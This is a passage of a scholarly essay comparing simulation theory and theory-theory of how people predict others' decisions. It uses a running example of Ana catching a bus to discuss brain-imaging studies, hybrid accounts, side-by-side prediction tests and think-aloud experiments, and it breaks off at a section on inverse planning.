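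These results are hard to reconcile with the view that the brain handles other people's preferences in a separate place. Participants could not have produced the signals for their partner just by projecting their own tastes, because the researchers had paired people with opposite tastes and selected choices that kept the two sets of values distinct. When participants chose for their partner, they seem to have applied their usual decision-making to the partner's preferences, much as simulation theorists propose.

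But a person who predicts Ana's decision doesn't carry it out. The closest match to this in the experiment is the partner's preference while participants chose for themselves, which the upper region tracked. That region could be the separate system for pretend decisions that Heal imagined, but fMRI cannot settle whether the two regions belong to one mechanism or two. Nicolle and colleagues think the upper region may be simulating whichever preferences are irrelevant at the time. They also suggest that, when participants chose for their partner, the region may have been estimating how much the participants' own values would influence the partner.

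The results do not rule out the use of a theory either. Someone who inferred, without simulation, that their partner much prefers the later sum would still need to represent the strength of that preference, and the brain activity representing it would vary with the same numbers. The participants had also learned how patient their partner was, and could have used this information with or without simulating the partner.

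### The region linked to thinking about beliefs

Jacob cites imaging research by Saxe and others which suggests that people use different brain areas to reason about beliefs than to represent goals, intentions and emotions. The area most closely linked with beliefs is the temporoparietal junction, above and behind the ear. In 2003, Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher reported that it responded more when people read stories about false beliefs than when they read about outdated photographs. Both kinds of story require the reader to track something that no longer matches the facts, so this requirement alone does not explain the difference.

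Saxe argues from people's systematic errors that they rely on a naive theory of psychology, and takes this specialisation to favour theory too. If people simulated others' beliefs by reusing whatever they form their own beliefs with, it would be surprising for thinking about beliefs to need its own brain region. But the finding, like Saxe's evidence from children, concerns how people attribute beliefs, and people who use a theory for that could still simulate decisions.

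The temporoparietal area is also involved in more than thinking about other people. Nicolle and colleagues found the same swap there as in the prefrontal cortex, with some parts tracking the choices participants carried out and neighbouring parts tracking those they only modelled, including their own. The area they analysed was broad and may not match the one Saxe studied, but the result suggests that at least part of this cortex separates the preferences a person is acting on from those they are only considering. Someone simulating another person's decision would also need this separation, to avoid acting on the pretend decision.

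Goldman points to a network of brain regions that is active when people remember their past, imagine their future, find their way around and take someone else's perspective. He takes this to show that imagination controls high-level simulation, because all of these activities involve a shift away from one's present point of view. The overlap does suggest that the activities have something in common, but this could be the ability to build a scene in one's mind, which people could do with stored information.

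### Why shared activity does not settle the matter

Activity in the same brain region for one's own states and other people's does not establish that people use the same process for both. Each small volume that fMRI measures contains a very large number of neurons, and different groups of them could be responding in the two cases. Jin and colleagues (2022) found that the detailed pattern of activity in the temporoparietal junction, the striatum and part of the cingulate cortex differed between people's own choices and other people's. This difference does not refute simulation, since people who simulate others still have to keep track of whose choice it is.

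A brain region may also have more than one function. The anterior insula responds to anger and to judgements of trustworthiness as well as to disgust, so activity there does not by itself show that an observer is feeling disgusted. Even an observer who does feel disgusted may have first worked out from a theory that the other person is disgusted, and felt a little disgust as a result, just as a sad story can make a reader sad.

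Theory-theorists can easily explain separate brain activity for predicting other people's choices and making one's own. They can also explain shared activity, because people might store what they know about choosing in the regions they use to choose. Simulation theorists can explain separate activity as the extra work of taking a process off-line. Morishita and Suzuki still consider it an open question whether learning from other people relies on specifically social mechanisms or general ones.

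Researchers can learn more by interfering with a brain region than by recording from it. Morishita and Suzuki describe a study that used magnetic stimulation and found that the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex regulates how much people imitate others whose actions are predictable. This is causal evidence, but it concerns imitation, not prediction. For decisions, the equivalent of the work on Huntington's disease would test whether people whose own choices have become reckless after brain damage expect others to be reckless too, even when they can correctly describe how cautious the others are.

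## Hybrid accounts: which steps of practical reasoning are simulated

Many researchers now think that people use both theory and simulation to read minds. This claim is so general that it is hard to dispute. Even Stich and Nichols, well-known critics of simulation theory, deny that they ever thought all predictions come from theory. A hybrid account is informative only if its defenders specify which steps people simulate and which they work out from theory.

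### The steps in predicting a decision

To predict Ana's decision, someone has to get through roughly seven steps, though not always in this order:

1. find out what Ana believes about buses, streets and taxis;
2. work out what else she will infer from those beliefs;
3. find out what she wants, and how badly;
4. work out what she could do to get it;
5. work out which of these options she will choose;
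6. allow for influences that are not reasons, such as a sleeping pill;
7. conclude that Ana will make this decision.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides hybrid accounts into two families. Botterill and Carruthers (1999) and Nichols and Stich (2003) hold that people mainly rely on a tacit theory and often supplement it with simulation. Heal, Goldman, and Currie and Ravenscroft hold that people mainly simulate but also need some theory. Perner and Kühberger (2005) also defend a simulation theory that includes some theory.

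In the table, "simulation" means that predictors use the mental system they would use for the same step in their own reasoning, and "theory" means that they rely on information about people. A dash marks a step that the account is not mainly about.

| Step | Botterill and Carruthers | Nichols and Stich | Heal | Currie and Ravenscroft | Goldman | Perner and Kühberger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
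| Find beliefs | theory | own beliefs by default, theory for differences | – | both | both | theory |
| Infer further beliefs | simulation | simulation | simulation | simulation | simulation | simulation |
| Find desires | theory | theory | – | both | both | theory |
| Work out options | both | simulation | simulation | simulation | simulation | simulation |
| Choose | theory | theory | simulation | simulation | simulation | simulation |
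| Allow for non-rational influences | theory | theory | theory | – | – | – |
| Attribute the result | theory | theory | some theory | – | introspection | theory |

All six accounts hold that people simulate each other's inferences. They disagree mainly about whether people simulate the choice itself, which is where predictions most often go wrong.

### Hybrids built around theory

In 1997, Stich and Nichols described a simple hybrid of this kind as a possibility, without endorsing it. For example, Ana hears on her way out that a football match has closed the road by the stadium. The predictor supposes that the road is closed, works out what follows, and expects Ana to believe the same. The predictor then uses a tacit theory to predict her decision from her new beliefs. This theory contains laws like the law of the practical syllogism and a list of exceptions and special cases. Botterill and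 Carruthers also hold that people use simulation to predict each other's inferences.

Ana could draw any number of conclusions from the news about the road, such as that the buses will be late, that the taxis will all be busy, or that her brother is at the match. Heal's argument about relevance suggests that nobody could store a theory of which conclusions will occur to her, so a theory-theorist might concede that we predict her inferences by simulation. But the argument also seems to apply to decisions, because someone choosing between a bus and a taxi has to pick out what matters from everything they know. A theory-theorist who accepts it for beliefs therefore needs a reason to resist it for decisions. The best reason available is that people often mispredict decisions but seldom mispredict inferences.

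Nichols and Stich gave a much fuller account in their 2003 book *Mindreading*, starting with pretend play. They propose that the human mind has a workspace, the Possible World Box, that holds things a person merely supposes, separate from the person's beliefs and desires. As Carruthers explains in a review of the book, a child who holds a pretend tea party for a teddy bear starts by putting the supposition of a tea party in the box. The child's ordinary inference system then draws conclusions from it, as it would from a belief. The child can also add new suppositions, for instance that a toy donkey has just arrived. The system that normally removes old beliefs that conflict with a new one also works here, so the child draws only on beliefs consistent with the pretence.

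Nichols and Stich suggest that the Possible World Box evolved for thinking about hypothetical situations, including in planning, and that people later used it for pretence. People also use it in mindreading, to represent the world as someone else sees it. By default, predictors assume that the other person shares their beliefs. Separate mechanisms detect what the person can perceive, what they want, and where their beliefs differ from the predictor's. Another system, the mindreading coordinator, coordinates this process and uses the predictor's inference and planning systems when needed. Nichols and Stich think that most of these components are innate but that children still have a lot to learn.

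This solves the problem of quarantine for beliefs that contradict the supposition. When the predictor puts "the last bus leaves from Mill Street" in the box, the clearing system keeps out the belief about Station Road and the memory of seeing the new stop. But it doesn't remove beliefs that are consistent with the supposition. If the predictor also knows that tonight's last bus will leave ten minutes early, the predictor will treat Ana as knowing it too, unless something else shows that she doesn't. If Nichols and Stich are right, people should find it easier to set aside knowledge that contradicts the other person's beliefs than knowledge that merely goes beyond them. An experimenter could test this by giving predictors both kinds of privileged information and comparing how often each kind affects their predictions.

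Nichols and Stich think that people work out what others want from information such as what someone says or reaches for, or what people of that sort usually want. This fits reasonably well with child development, since children understand that people can want different things before they understand that people can hold different beliefs. If children assumed that everyone shared their own desires, we might expect them to take longer to learn that desires differ.

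Once the predictor has identified a goal, the planning system works out how to achieve it. The predictor doesn't have to want the goal, or even pretend to. A travel agent can work out the best trains to Vienna for a customer without wanting to go there. Similarly, the predictor can work out how to catch the last bus from Mill Street and expect Ana to do that. Nichols and Stich therefore allow that people reuse the part of their own practical reasoning that finds means to ends, without assuming that people can feed pretend desires into the whole system and let it decide.

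### Carruthers's criticisms

Carruthers calls the part of Nichols and Stich's book about understanding other people "an outstanding achievement" and objects mainly to the part about self-knowledge. Nichols and Stich hold that people detect their own mental states with monitoring mechanisms separate from the ones they use to detect other people's. They propose at least one for perceptual experiences and at least one for propositional attitudes. Carruthers complains that the evidence for the monitoring mechanisms relies heavily on a few studies that nobody has replicated.

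Carruthers also argues that a separate monitor for one's own experiences would be redundant. To work out what Ana can see, a predictor has to look at Ana and her surroundings and trace her line of sight. The mechanism that detects other people's perceptions must therefore already receive the predictor's own perceptions as input, and it could easily detect those as well.

Nichols and Stich claimed that a monitor for a person's own beliefs would be simple to build, because it would only have to take a belief such as "the bus leaves from Station Road" and put "I believe that" in front. Carruthers replies that people have millions of stored beliefs, so the monitor would need a way to search them. If it dealt only with beliefs currently in use, it would need connections to all the many systems that might be using one. Carruthers thinks people instead learn about their own attitudes by interpreting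 their inner speech and mental images, much as they interpret what other people say.

These objections, if right, do little to weaken Nichols and Stich's account of how people predict Ana's decision, because it doesn't require predictors to monitor their own states. They are a bigger problem for Goldman's account, which requires predictors to recognise their own pretend decision by introspection before attributing it to her.

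### Hybrids built around simulation

Heal separates simulated steps from the rest by the kind of connection between one mental state and the next. Stich and Nichols quote Heal as saying that simulation theorists should be confident only about cases where the process starts and ends with states that have content, and the second content follows rationally or intelligibly from the first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two cases. If you want sushi and believe that you can order it by calling Yama Sushi, I can predict that you will call by imagining the same desire and belief and seeing what I would decide. But if you have taken a drug, I can't work out its effects this way, because the drug does not give you a reason for anything. I need to know what such drugs do to people. In Ana's case, Heal would say that people simulate her reasoning about the bus, but if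 she has taken a sleeping pill, they need information about the pill's effects to predict that she will doze off on the bench and miss the bus.

The boundary is clear in these cases but unclear in between, because Heal also counts some departures from strict logic as intelligible. Heal suggests that we can see "from the inside" why someone would do an intelligible action. Stich and Nichols suspect that this only means we find the action easy to predict. They also point out that philosophers and psychologists have offered justifications both for judging Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller and for holding on to a discredited belief. If having some justification makes a mistake intelligible, people should be able to simulate both mistakes, but they predict only the first.

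Heal also says less about where a simulation starts. As Nichols and Stich note, Heal asks how people move from some information about a person's thoughts to conclusions about further thoughts, and takes the initial information for granted. This leaves much of Ana's case unexplained, because the hard part may be realising that she hasn't heard about the move.

Currie and Ravenscroft accept that people sometimes don't simulate. If I know that Little Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, I can conclude by simple logic that he is happy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may still be simulating in the background. Everyone knows the rule has exceptions. Jimmy might not be happy if the dollar had fallen out of his grandmother's purse and he knew she needed it. People could notice such exceptions by imagining his situation instead of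 adding each one to the rule. This would help with the "other things being equal" clauses that cause so much trouble for theory-theory. The suggestion is plausible but not yet established, and a theory-theorist can reply that people store the exceptions along with the rule.

If people sometimes predict without simulating, it is unclear what it means to say that simulation is central to mindreading. In 2006, Goldman proposed that mindreading is often based on simulation, but declined to say how often. Currie and Ravenscroft have a better idea. They judge how important an ability is to a task by how much worse people do without it, so simulation is central if people who could not simulate would be much worse at mindreading. Simulation theorists have not said how much worse would count, but evidence could at least bear on this version of the claim.

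Goldman's mature view is the most detailed hybrid of this kind. On this view, people predict decisions using imagination that directs other systems, such as the visual system when they picture a scene or the decision-making system when they imagine choosing. Theory can help them adjust their own beliefs and desires to fit the other person.

In the encyclopedia's example, you want to know how an acquaintance will vote. When you imagine being in the polling booth, candidate A seems the obvious choice. Then you wonder whether the acquaintance would see it that way. You remember things they have said, and perhaps how they dress or what they eat, and try to imagine being someone who talks and lives like that, as an actor gets into a role. From that position, candidate B seems the natural choice. The process may feel like this, but something has to make a person's diet seem relevant to their vote,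 most likely information about what sort of people vote for whom. In cases like this, theory may do more than help with adjustments, since it accounts for most of the change in your prediction from A to B.

Perner's division differs from all of these because it concerns attitudes and their contents as much as steps of reasoning. Perner argued in 1994 that predictors simulate to work out the content of another person's thought, but need a theory to tell whether the person believes it, knows it or is only pretending. In Ana's case, the predictor thinks about buses to arrive at "the last bus leaves from Mill Street", and uses a theory of belief and knowledge to work out that Ana believes this and will say she knows it, but doesn't know it. Perner's five-year-olds, who got John's belief right but not what he would say he knew, fit this picture well because they could work out the content but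 still struggled with the attitude.

### Two hybrids predict Ana

Suppose Ana only wants to catch her bus, which she thinks leaves from Mill Street, while the predictor thinks it leaves from Station Road. On both Nichols and Stich's account and Goldman's, the predictor starts from their own beliefs, replaces the one about where the bus leaves, and concludes that Ana will go to Mill Street. The predictor reaches that conclusion with their own planning system on Nichols and Stich's account, and with their whole decision system, run off-line, on Goldman's. On either account, a predictor who fails to replace the belief will wrongly expect Ana at Station Road, so egocentric errors about beliefs can't tell us which of these hybrids is right.

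Suppose instead that there is a taxi rank outside Ana's office. A taxi costs £15 and would get her home in ten minutes, while the bus costs £2 and takes forty. Ana wants to save money and to get home.

On Nichols and Stich's account, the planner can work out that Ana should walk to Mill Street to save money or take the taxi to get home soon. It cannot determine which goal matters more to her, so the predictor needs further information, such as that she always complains about fares, or that people tend to go home the way they usually do. On Goldman's account, the predictor feeds pretend versions of both desires into their own decision system, which weighs them against each other. If the predictor knows little about how strongly Ana feels, the result will depend heavily on the predictor's own attitudes to money and waiting.

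The two accounts have different consequences for two predictors who have the same information about Ana, one of whom has just spent half an hour at a bus stop in the rain. If Goldman is right, the wet predictor should be more likely to expect her to take the taxi. Stich and Nichols make a similar point about anger. Someone who is furious because they think a colleague has deleted their files may decide differently than they would when calm, off-line as well as on-line, and so mispredict someone who is calm. On Nichols and Stich's account, the rain should not affect how the predictor weighs Ana's goals unless it changes what the predictor believes about her.

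The two accounts should also differ over influences on choice that most people have never heard of. Suppose Ana has a nonrefundable ticket for tonight's bus. People often stick with a plan because they have paid for it, even though the money is gone whatever they do. If Goldman is right, a predictor who has this tendency without knowing it should reproduce it off-line. If Nichols and Stich are right, the predictor will take it into account only if the predictor's theory of people includes it.

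The evidence is mixed. Students failed to predict what price they would want for a mug once they owned it, as we would expect if people do not simulate choices. But people who had just exercised were more likely to think that lost hikers would be bothered by thirst, as we would expect if people consult their own responses. These results may be compatible, because the thirst experiment concerns a bodily feeling rather than a choice. People might simulate how it feels to be thirsty or cold and use a theory to predict what someone will do about it.

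### Whether a hybrid can fit any result

That last suggestion is reasonable, but it also illustrates the most common complaint about hybrids, which is that they can explain any result after the fact. I assigned one of two conflicting results to simulation and the other to theory, and anyone could do the same with any other pair. A hybrid theorist can attribute a correct prediction to simulation, and a wrong one to a bad theory or to simulation with the wrong inputs.

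Stich and Nichols brought this charge against Heal, but their own amended version of Heal's view, which drops the appeal to rationality, has the same weakness. They admit that it doesn't predict which errors people will make and can explain any that turn up. They correctly reply that theory-theory is no better, but this doesn't help hybrids much. A hybrid has more parts than either of the theories it combines, and the extra parts should bring some advantage.

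People can defend opposite hybrids with the same evidence. Jewell (2016), in *An Investigation into Hybrid Models of Mindreading*, divides theory into two types, a learned network that works quickly and without effort, and the slower conceptual knowledge that philosophers usually mean by "folk psychology". Jewell argues that the network is the default way of predicting beliefs and desires, and that egocentric bias is compatible with this. Goldman takes the same bias as evidence that simulation is the default. "Default" is also ambiguous. It might mean the process that people use most often, or the one they use whenever every process is available. If people have the time and information to simulate for only one prediction in ten, but always do so when they can, simulation is the default only in the second sense.

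The charge that hybrid accounts can't be tested doesn't apply equally to all of them. Evidence can show a hybrid to be wrong if its defenders specify in advance which steps are simulated. For example, Nichols and Stich say that people use their own inference and belief-updating systems on the contents of the Possible World Box. If so, people should be good at predicting what others will come to believe, even when those beliefs are mistaken.

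Most observers in the suicide-note experiment didn't expect people to go on believing in their talent. This seems to count against the claim that we simulate belief-updating, because the observers failed to predict a belief, not a choice. If they had run the same updating system on the same two pieces of news, they should have kept the discredited belief within the supposition too, and predicted correctly. Nichols and Stich could reply that real participants have more than the announcement to go on, because they spend the time between the two announcements thinking of reasons why they might be talented. The experiment was also very small. I wouldn't reject the account on this basis, but a larger version would be a real test, because a hybrid account that assigns belief-updating to simulation has to explain any systematic failure to predict it.

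People generally predict others' inferences better than their decisions. This supports the hybrid account less than it seems to, because Nichols and Stich designed the account to fit a pattern they had already noticed. The account would gain more support if it correctly predicted, before observers were tested, which of several little-known effects they would foresee.

### Whether "theory" and "simulation" name separate processes

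Apperly thinks the problem extends beyond any particular hybrid account. *Beyond Simulation-Theory and Theory-Theory* (2008) argues that behavioural experiments have given researchers no clear way to tell the two theories apart. Some researchers claimed that brain imaging could do this, but Apperly replies that, at least for propositional attitudes like belief, imaging had not produced data that distinguished the theories and might never do so. Apperly attributes this to the debate itself rather than to brain imaging, and wants models that describe specific cognitive and neural processes more closely than either theory does.

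The charge is awkward for hybrids because a hybrid account is only as clear as its notions of theory and simulation. Even the step that all six hybrids assign to simulation can be described another way. A theory-theorist can say that the predictor applies the principle that people believe what follows from their other beliefs, and uses their own reasoning only to find out what follows. Someone predicting another person's answer to a sum could use a calculator in the same way, and nobody would say that the calculator was simulating that person. If the predictor's reasoning is unreliable in the same way as the other person's, both descriptions even lead to the same mistakes.

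I think Apperly is right that the labels often get in the way here. Calling the borrowed inference "simulation" or "looking up a fact for use in a theory" doesn't change what anyone will observe. But we can test whether predictors use their own inference system: if they do, a distraction that keeps it busy should also make their predictions of other people's inferences less accurate. The table is still useful without its labels if we read each entry as an answer to a testable question like this one.

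Some research since 2008 has moved in the direction Apperly wanted. In Suzuki and colleagues' experiment on rewards and Nicolle and colleagues' on delayed payments, the researchers had to specify a process and the quantities it works on before they could look for it in the brain. Neither experiment settles whether people simulate decisions.

### What a hybrid must specify

To be testable, a hybrid account has to identify the mental system that does each step, say whether predictors use the same system for their own decisions, and specify what can drive it. Stich and Nichols point out that a pretend state can't have all the effects of a real one, or it would be a real one, so anyone who relies on pretend states should specify which effects they keep. A pretend desire to get home soon must not make the predictor call a taxi. But predicting Ana depends on whether that desire makes the predictor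 impatient, and an account that doesn't specify this can explain a wrong prediction about her by saying that it does or that it doesn't.

Saxe (2009), in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think*, argues that there is good evidence for two kinds of mechanism, one in which observers reuse their own system and end up in a state like the other person's, and one in which they attribute mental states. Saxe finds no evidence that the reused systems feed into the ones that do the attributing. Most hybrids built around simulation need such a link, and so does any theory-centred hybrid in which predictions use the results of borrowed inference. An account that lists the right components could still be wrong about how they are connected.

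Finally, a hybrid account has to say which method people follow when the two disagree. If a simulation leads to Mill Street but Ana's colleague says that Ana always takes a taxi on Fridays, most people would surely trust the colleague. A hybrid that doesn't specify when people override a simulation can attribute every correct prediction to whichever method gave the right answer.

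## When people simulate and when they theorise

If people use both simulation and theory, psychologists need a way to tell the two apart before they can find out what determines which one people use on a given occasion. In 1999, Josef Perner, Anton Kühberger and two colleagues proposed a test that works even when people predict correctly.

### Predicting two cases separately or side by side

Ana's nonrefundable ticket illustrates the test. One group of predictors hears about the ticket and says how likely she is to take the bus. A second group hears the same story without the ticket and makes the same prediction. A third group hears both versions and makes a prediction for each.

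If people use a theory, the third group, which hears both stories, should predict the biggest effect. The stories differ only in the ticket, so comparing them draws attention to a factor that someone who hears one story might never consider. The comparison should not help simulation, because the ticket affects a predictor's own decision-making whether or not the predictor notices it. It may even make simulation less accurate, since a predictor who has just imagined deciding without the ticket may carry that decision over to the other version. Harris and Goldman had made a similar complaint when Stich told his students about both groups of Langer's office workers at once.

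Perner and his colleagues asked observers to predict other people's estimates of little-known quantities, such as the area of Brazil. In two experiments, the length of the response scale influenced the estimates. Observers' predictions reflected this influence more strongly when they saw both scales together, which suggests that they were using a theory. In a third experiment, people who guessed freely tended to be far from the truth, while people who answered on a suitable scale were much more realistic. Observers' predictions reflected this difference more strongly when they considered the two conditions separately, which suggests that they were simulating.

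The third result may show only actual-situation simulation, which Stich and Nichols never disputed, since observers who don't know the area of Brazil can guess it themselves. Observers could also have made their own estimates using the response scales, so it is more surprising that the first two results supported theory. But observers who see two scales may infer that the experimenter expects the scales to matter. They would then be using a theory about experimenters rather than one about how people estimate.

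The method has also been extended to decisions. Perner and Kühberger (2002), in *Framing and the theory-simulation controversy*, applied it to framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. Framing suits the method well because seeing both descriptions would make the effect easier to spot for a predictor who knows about framing, but could weaken it in a simulation, since the predictor may notice that the descriptions are equivalent.

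### Feelings and self-reports

Bazinger and Kühberger, who had argued that a correlation with one's own answers proves little, recommended side-by-side predictions and two other methods, one of which is to study "hot" processes, in which feelings influence the outcome. People can apply a theory of anger calmly, but to simulate an angry person's decision they need something like anger. Van Boven and Loewenstein's study of thirst at the gym comes close to this method. The method is less useful for cases such as Ana's belief about the bus stop, which involves little feeling.

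The other method is to ask people how they reached their prediction. The answers can be revealing, as when undergraduates explained their predictions about married couples by saying that people want to look good. But people can be wrong about the reasons for their own choices, as the garment shoppers were, so they can also be wrong about how they predicted someone else's choice.

### Thinking aloud

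People who describe their thoughts while working on a problem have less time to make up an explanation of their reasoning. In *Arbitrating Between Theory-Theory and Simulation Theory*, Wilkinson, Ball and Cooper (2010) asked 90 people at Lancaster University to think aloud about stories that end badly. One group imagined that the events had happened to them and said how bad they would feel. A second group compared themselves with a character, and a third compared two characters. People in these two groups said who would feel worse.

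In two of the four stories, the characters had some control over what happened. They did badly on an assignment, or disliked a course after deciding whether to switch. In the other two, the outcome was supposed to be beyond their control. They lost a game of table football after scoring an own goal, or missed a flight by five or thirty minutes.

The researchers labelled each line of the transcripts as theorising, simulation or ambiguous. Theorising meant relying on a general rule, often in the form "The person will feel x because of y". For example, one participant thought Mike would feel more regret than Timmy because Mike had made a bad decision, while Timmy had chosen not to make one. Simulation meant running through someone's thoughts or feelings in the situation. One participant said that they weren't very competitive and would be only a little disappointed, but that Jim might think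 he should have worked harder.

The table gives the average percentage of lines with each label. The remaining lines were ambiguous.

| Participants thought about | Controllable: theorising | Controllable: simulation | Uncontrollable: theorising | Uncontrollable: simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only themselves | 33% | 52% | 46% | 40% |
| themselves and another person | 49% | 24% | 69% | 20% |
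| two other people | 65% | 20% | 75% | 15% |

Overall, theorising made up 49% of lines when the outcome was controllable and 63% when it was not (*p* < 0.001). Simulation fell from 32% to 25%, a barely significant difference (*p* = 0.049). Participants who thought only about themselves simulated much more than the other two groups.

Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that controllable outcomes prompt more simulation because people can imagine more ways for things to have gone better, but their own pre-test doesn't support this. The 13 people asked to list ways each situation could have turned out better listed an average of 2.69 for the uncontrollable stories and 2.38 for the controllable ones, a difference that was not significant. The two sets of stories also did not differ much in controllability, the feature meant to separate them. The same people rated the "uncontrollable" outcomes 5.31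 out of 10 for controllability and the others 6.54.

Familiarity is another possible explanation. Both controllable stories were about university courses, and the participants were at a university. The pre-test raters found these stories slightly more familiar. The difference was not significant, but a test with 13 people could easily miss a real one.

The coding is also somewhat uncertain. A second coder checked a tenth of the transcripts and agreed with the first coder 74% of the time. If both coders used the three labels about as often as the averages suggest, they would agree on roughly 42% of lines by chance. The agreement is better than chance but moderate, and the difference in simulation between the two kinds of story is only seven percentage points.

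The missed flights are a version of the story of Mr Crane and Mr Tees, which Goldman used as evidence for simulation. Kahneman and Tversky's students compared two other people. In the group that did the same here, 75% of the remarks about uncontrollable outcomes were theorising and only 15% were simulation. These figures, which also include the football story, suggest that people readily justify such judgements with rules, but they don't show that the rules produced the judgements.

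### Similarity to the target

Simulation uses oneself as a model, which works best for people like oneself, so we might expect people to simulate those who seem similar. In 2004, the psychologist Daniel Ames reported three studies in which people projected their own mental states onto others who seemed similar and relied on stereotypes for those who seemed different. Ishii and Takezawa (2017) tried to reproduce this in four studies in *Strategies for the inference of mental states*, but their participants projected to the same extent however similar the target seemed.

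The effect of similarity may depend on what people focus on when they make the comparison. Ames, Mor and Toma found in two studies that when the target's group was in focus, people looking for differences projected more and stereotyped less than people looking for similarities. When the participants themselves were in focus, looking for differences had the opposite effect. This makes sense if looking for differences moves a judgement away from its starting point, but it also makes similarity a less straightforward trigger for projection than Ames first proposed.

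Brain-imaging evidence fits the simple version better. In *Dissociable Medial Prefrontal Contributions to Judgments of Similar and Dissimilar Others*, Mitchell, Macrae and Banaji (2006) had 15 people read about two strangers, one liberal and one conservative, and then, in a scanner, judge the opinions and tastes of both strangers and themselves. The researchers later worked out which stranger each participant felt closer to by measuring how quickly they paired words for themselves with each one. A lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex, which also responds when people think about themselves, was more active for the similar stranger, and an upper part was more active for the dissimilar one.

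The sample was small, and the division into groups was rough. The eight participants classed as similar to the liberal were on average 120 milliseconds faster at pairing themselves with the liberal than with the conservative. The other seven were only about 13 milliseconds faster with the conservative, so they hardly favoured either. Across all 15 participants, however, activity in both regions also varied with how strongly they associated themselves with the liberal.

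Schurz, Kogler and colleagues (2015), in *Differentiating Self-Projection from Simulation during Mentalizing*, tested whether this activity reflects simulation. They showed 24 students pairs of colours and asked which colour they preferred, which a typical student of their own sex would prefer, and which a typical retiree of the opposite sex would prefer. Some pairs contained two different colours, such as green and blue, and others two shades of the same colour.

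People can apply a theory only to things they have concepts for. Schurz and colleagues reasoned that students might have opinions about who likes blue, but would have to simulate a preference between two similar greens. They asked students to judge which of two colours, or two similar shades, another student or a retiree would prefer. If activity near the midline of the brain reflects simulation, it should be strongest when students judge shades for another student. Activity there was higher for the student than for the retiree, but it made no difference whether students were judging colours or shades. Other regions, on the right side of the brain, responded as the researchers expected if students were using a theory. The researchers concluded that people use both strategies at once.

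The students' answers cast doubt on the design's assumption that they could not theorise about shades. Their predictions matched their own preferences less often for the retiree than for the other student, and this gap was larger for shades than for different colours. If they had been unable to theorise about shades, they would have had little besides their own preference to go on. They probably had some idea of the greens that retirees like, such as darker or duller ones, and could apply it without names for the shades.

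### Familiarity, effort and other triggers

Researchers disagree about whether familiarity makes people more or less likely to simulate. Peter Mitchell, Gregory Currie and Fenja Ziegler argued in 2009 that people simulate by default and use rules as a short cut in familiar situations. In *Examining the theory theory versus simulation theory debate via counterfactual scenarios*, Wilkinson (2011) reported two think-aloud experiments in which people simulated more and theorised less when stories were familiar. In one of them, emotional stories had the same effect. However, familiar stories may also remind people of their own experiences, so someone who is only remembering how it felt to fail an exam may sound as if they are simulating.

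Wilkinson and Ball (2013), in *Dual Processes in Mental State Understanding*, propose that people theorise quickly and easily, and simulate slowly and with effort when a stored rule is not enough. They rely partly on a 2009 study by Lindsay Atkinson and colleagues, who asked people which of two characters would feel worse. When a series of actions ends badly, people tend to pick the character who acted last, even when hurried. They also tend to expect more regret from someone who acted than from someone who did nothing, but they did this less often when hurried. Wilkinson and Ball conclude that people use a rule for the first judgement and simulation for the second.

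The second judgement takes longer, but the results don't show that people spend the extra time simulating. Atkinson and colleagues thought people needed it to compare the two characters' situations. Wilkinson and Ball's explanation is also hard to reconcile with the earlier coding, because the remark about Mike and Timmy, which Wilkinson and colleagues gave as an example of *theorising*, is exactly this kind of judgement.

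Wilkinson and Ball also describe what might happen when the two methods conflict. We might expect a student who fails an important assignment to be upset, until we learn that they spent every evening that week in the pub. According to Wilkinson and Ball, we may then run a simulation, conclude that the assignment didn't matter much to the student, and use a further process to resolve the conflict. But we could also reach this conclusion from the rule that people work hard at what they care about. Wilkinson and Ball also don't specify how the further process chooses between the two answers.

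It isn't settled whether simulation takes effort. Goldman thinks it can be nearly automatic, though the sandbox experiments that Samuel and colleagues published in 2025 gave little sign that adults automatically simulate others' beliefs. More generally, David Melnikoff and John Bargh have argued that speed, lack of effort and lack of intention don't reliably occur together. If so, the quickness of a judgement would not show that it has the other features Wilkinson and Ball attribute to theorising.

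The amount of information available may matter too. In research by Kuehberger and colleagues, observers who watched someone look along the row predicted the preference for the rightmost item, while those who only read a description did not. A person who has been told little may have nothing to simulate with and fall back on theory.

The estimates of Brazil's area give little support to Heal's proposal that people simulate only rational processes. Someone who knows almost nothing about the subject might reasonably treat the answer options as a hint, yet observers seemed to use theory to predict how the scales would influence the estimates.

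| Proposed trigger | Proposed effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Similar target | more simulation | four failed attempts to reproduce the behavioural effect; at least two studies found related brain activity |
| Thinking about oneself | more simulation | two or more think-aloud experiments, all by one team |
| Controllable outcome | more simulation | one team, with few stories and a marginal result |
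| Familiar situation | disputed | one team found more simulation in two experiments |
| Emotional situation | more simulation | one think-aloud experiment; consistent with the studies of thirst and touch |
| Time and effort available | more simulation | indirect |
| Rational process | more simulation | people also foresee some irrational judgements |

None of these triggers is well established for predictions of what someone will decide. The think-aloud stories were about regret and disappointment, and the brain studies were about opinions and tastes.

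### Whether these methods can detect an unconscious process

People can only report thoughts they are aware of, and both theorising and simulation may be unconscious. Someone could simulate Mr Tees in an instant, conclude that he feels worse, and then say "He'll be more upset because he only just missed it", which a coder would label as theorising. The opposite mistake is also possible, since someone may apply a rule to themselves and say "I'd be furious". Think-aloud studies are therefore better evidence of how people explain and check their predictions than of how they first arrive at them.

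Side-by-side predictions don't depend on what people say about their own thinking, so they could in principle detect an unconscious process. But they rely on the assumption that a theory works better when people can compare two cases, which is plausible if people consult explicit rules. A tacit theory, perhaps stored in a network, might respond to Ana's ticket without the predictor noticing it, in which case comparing the cases wouldn't improve the prediction. A result that looks like simulation could then come from a tacit theory. The test is therefore better at detecting conscious theorising than at ruling out the unconscious kind that most theory-theorists have in mind.

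## Explaining an observed action: reasoning backwards from what someone did

An observer sees Ana walking towards Mill Street and wants to know why. She may not have heard that the stop has moved, or she may have heard and be going there for some other reason. On Gordon and Goldman's account, the observer tries out pairs of beliefs and desires off-line and keeps those that lead to the decision to walk there. Many pairs usually pass this test, which does not rank them.

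Since the 2000s, cognitive scientists have developed a method for ranking possible explanations of an action, called inverse planning. It assumes that people plan roughly rationally, so their beliefs and goals can be inferred from their actions. The observer considers how likely a person with a certain belief and goal would be to act that way, and how likely the person was to have that belief and goal in the first place.

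### The formula and Ana's walk

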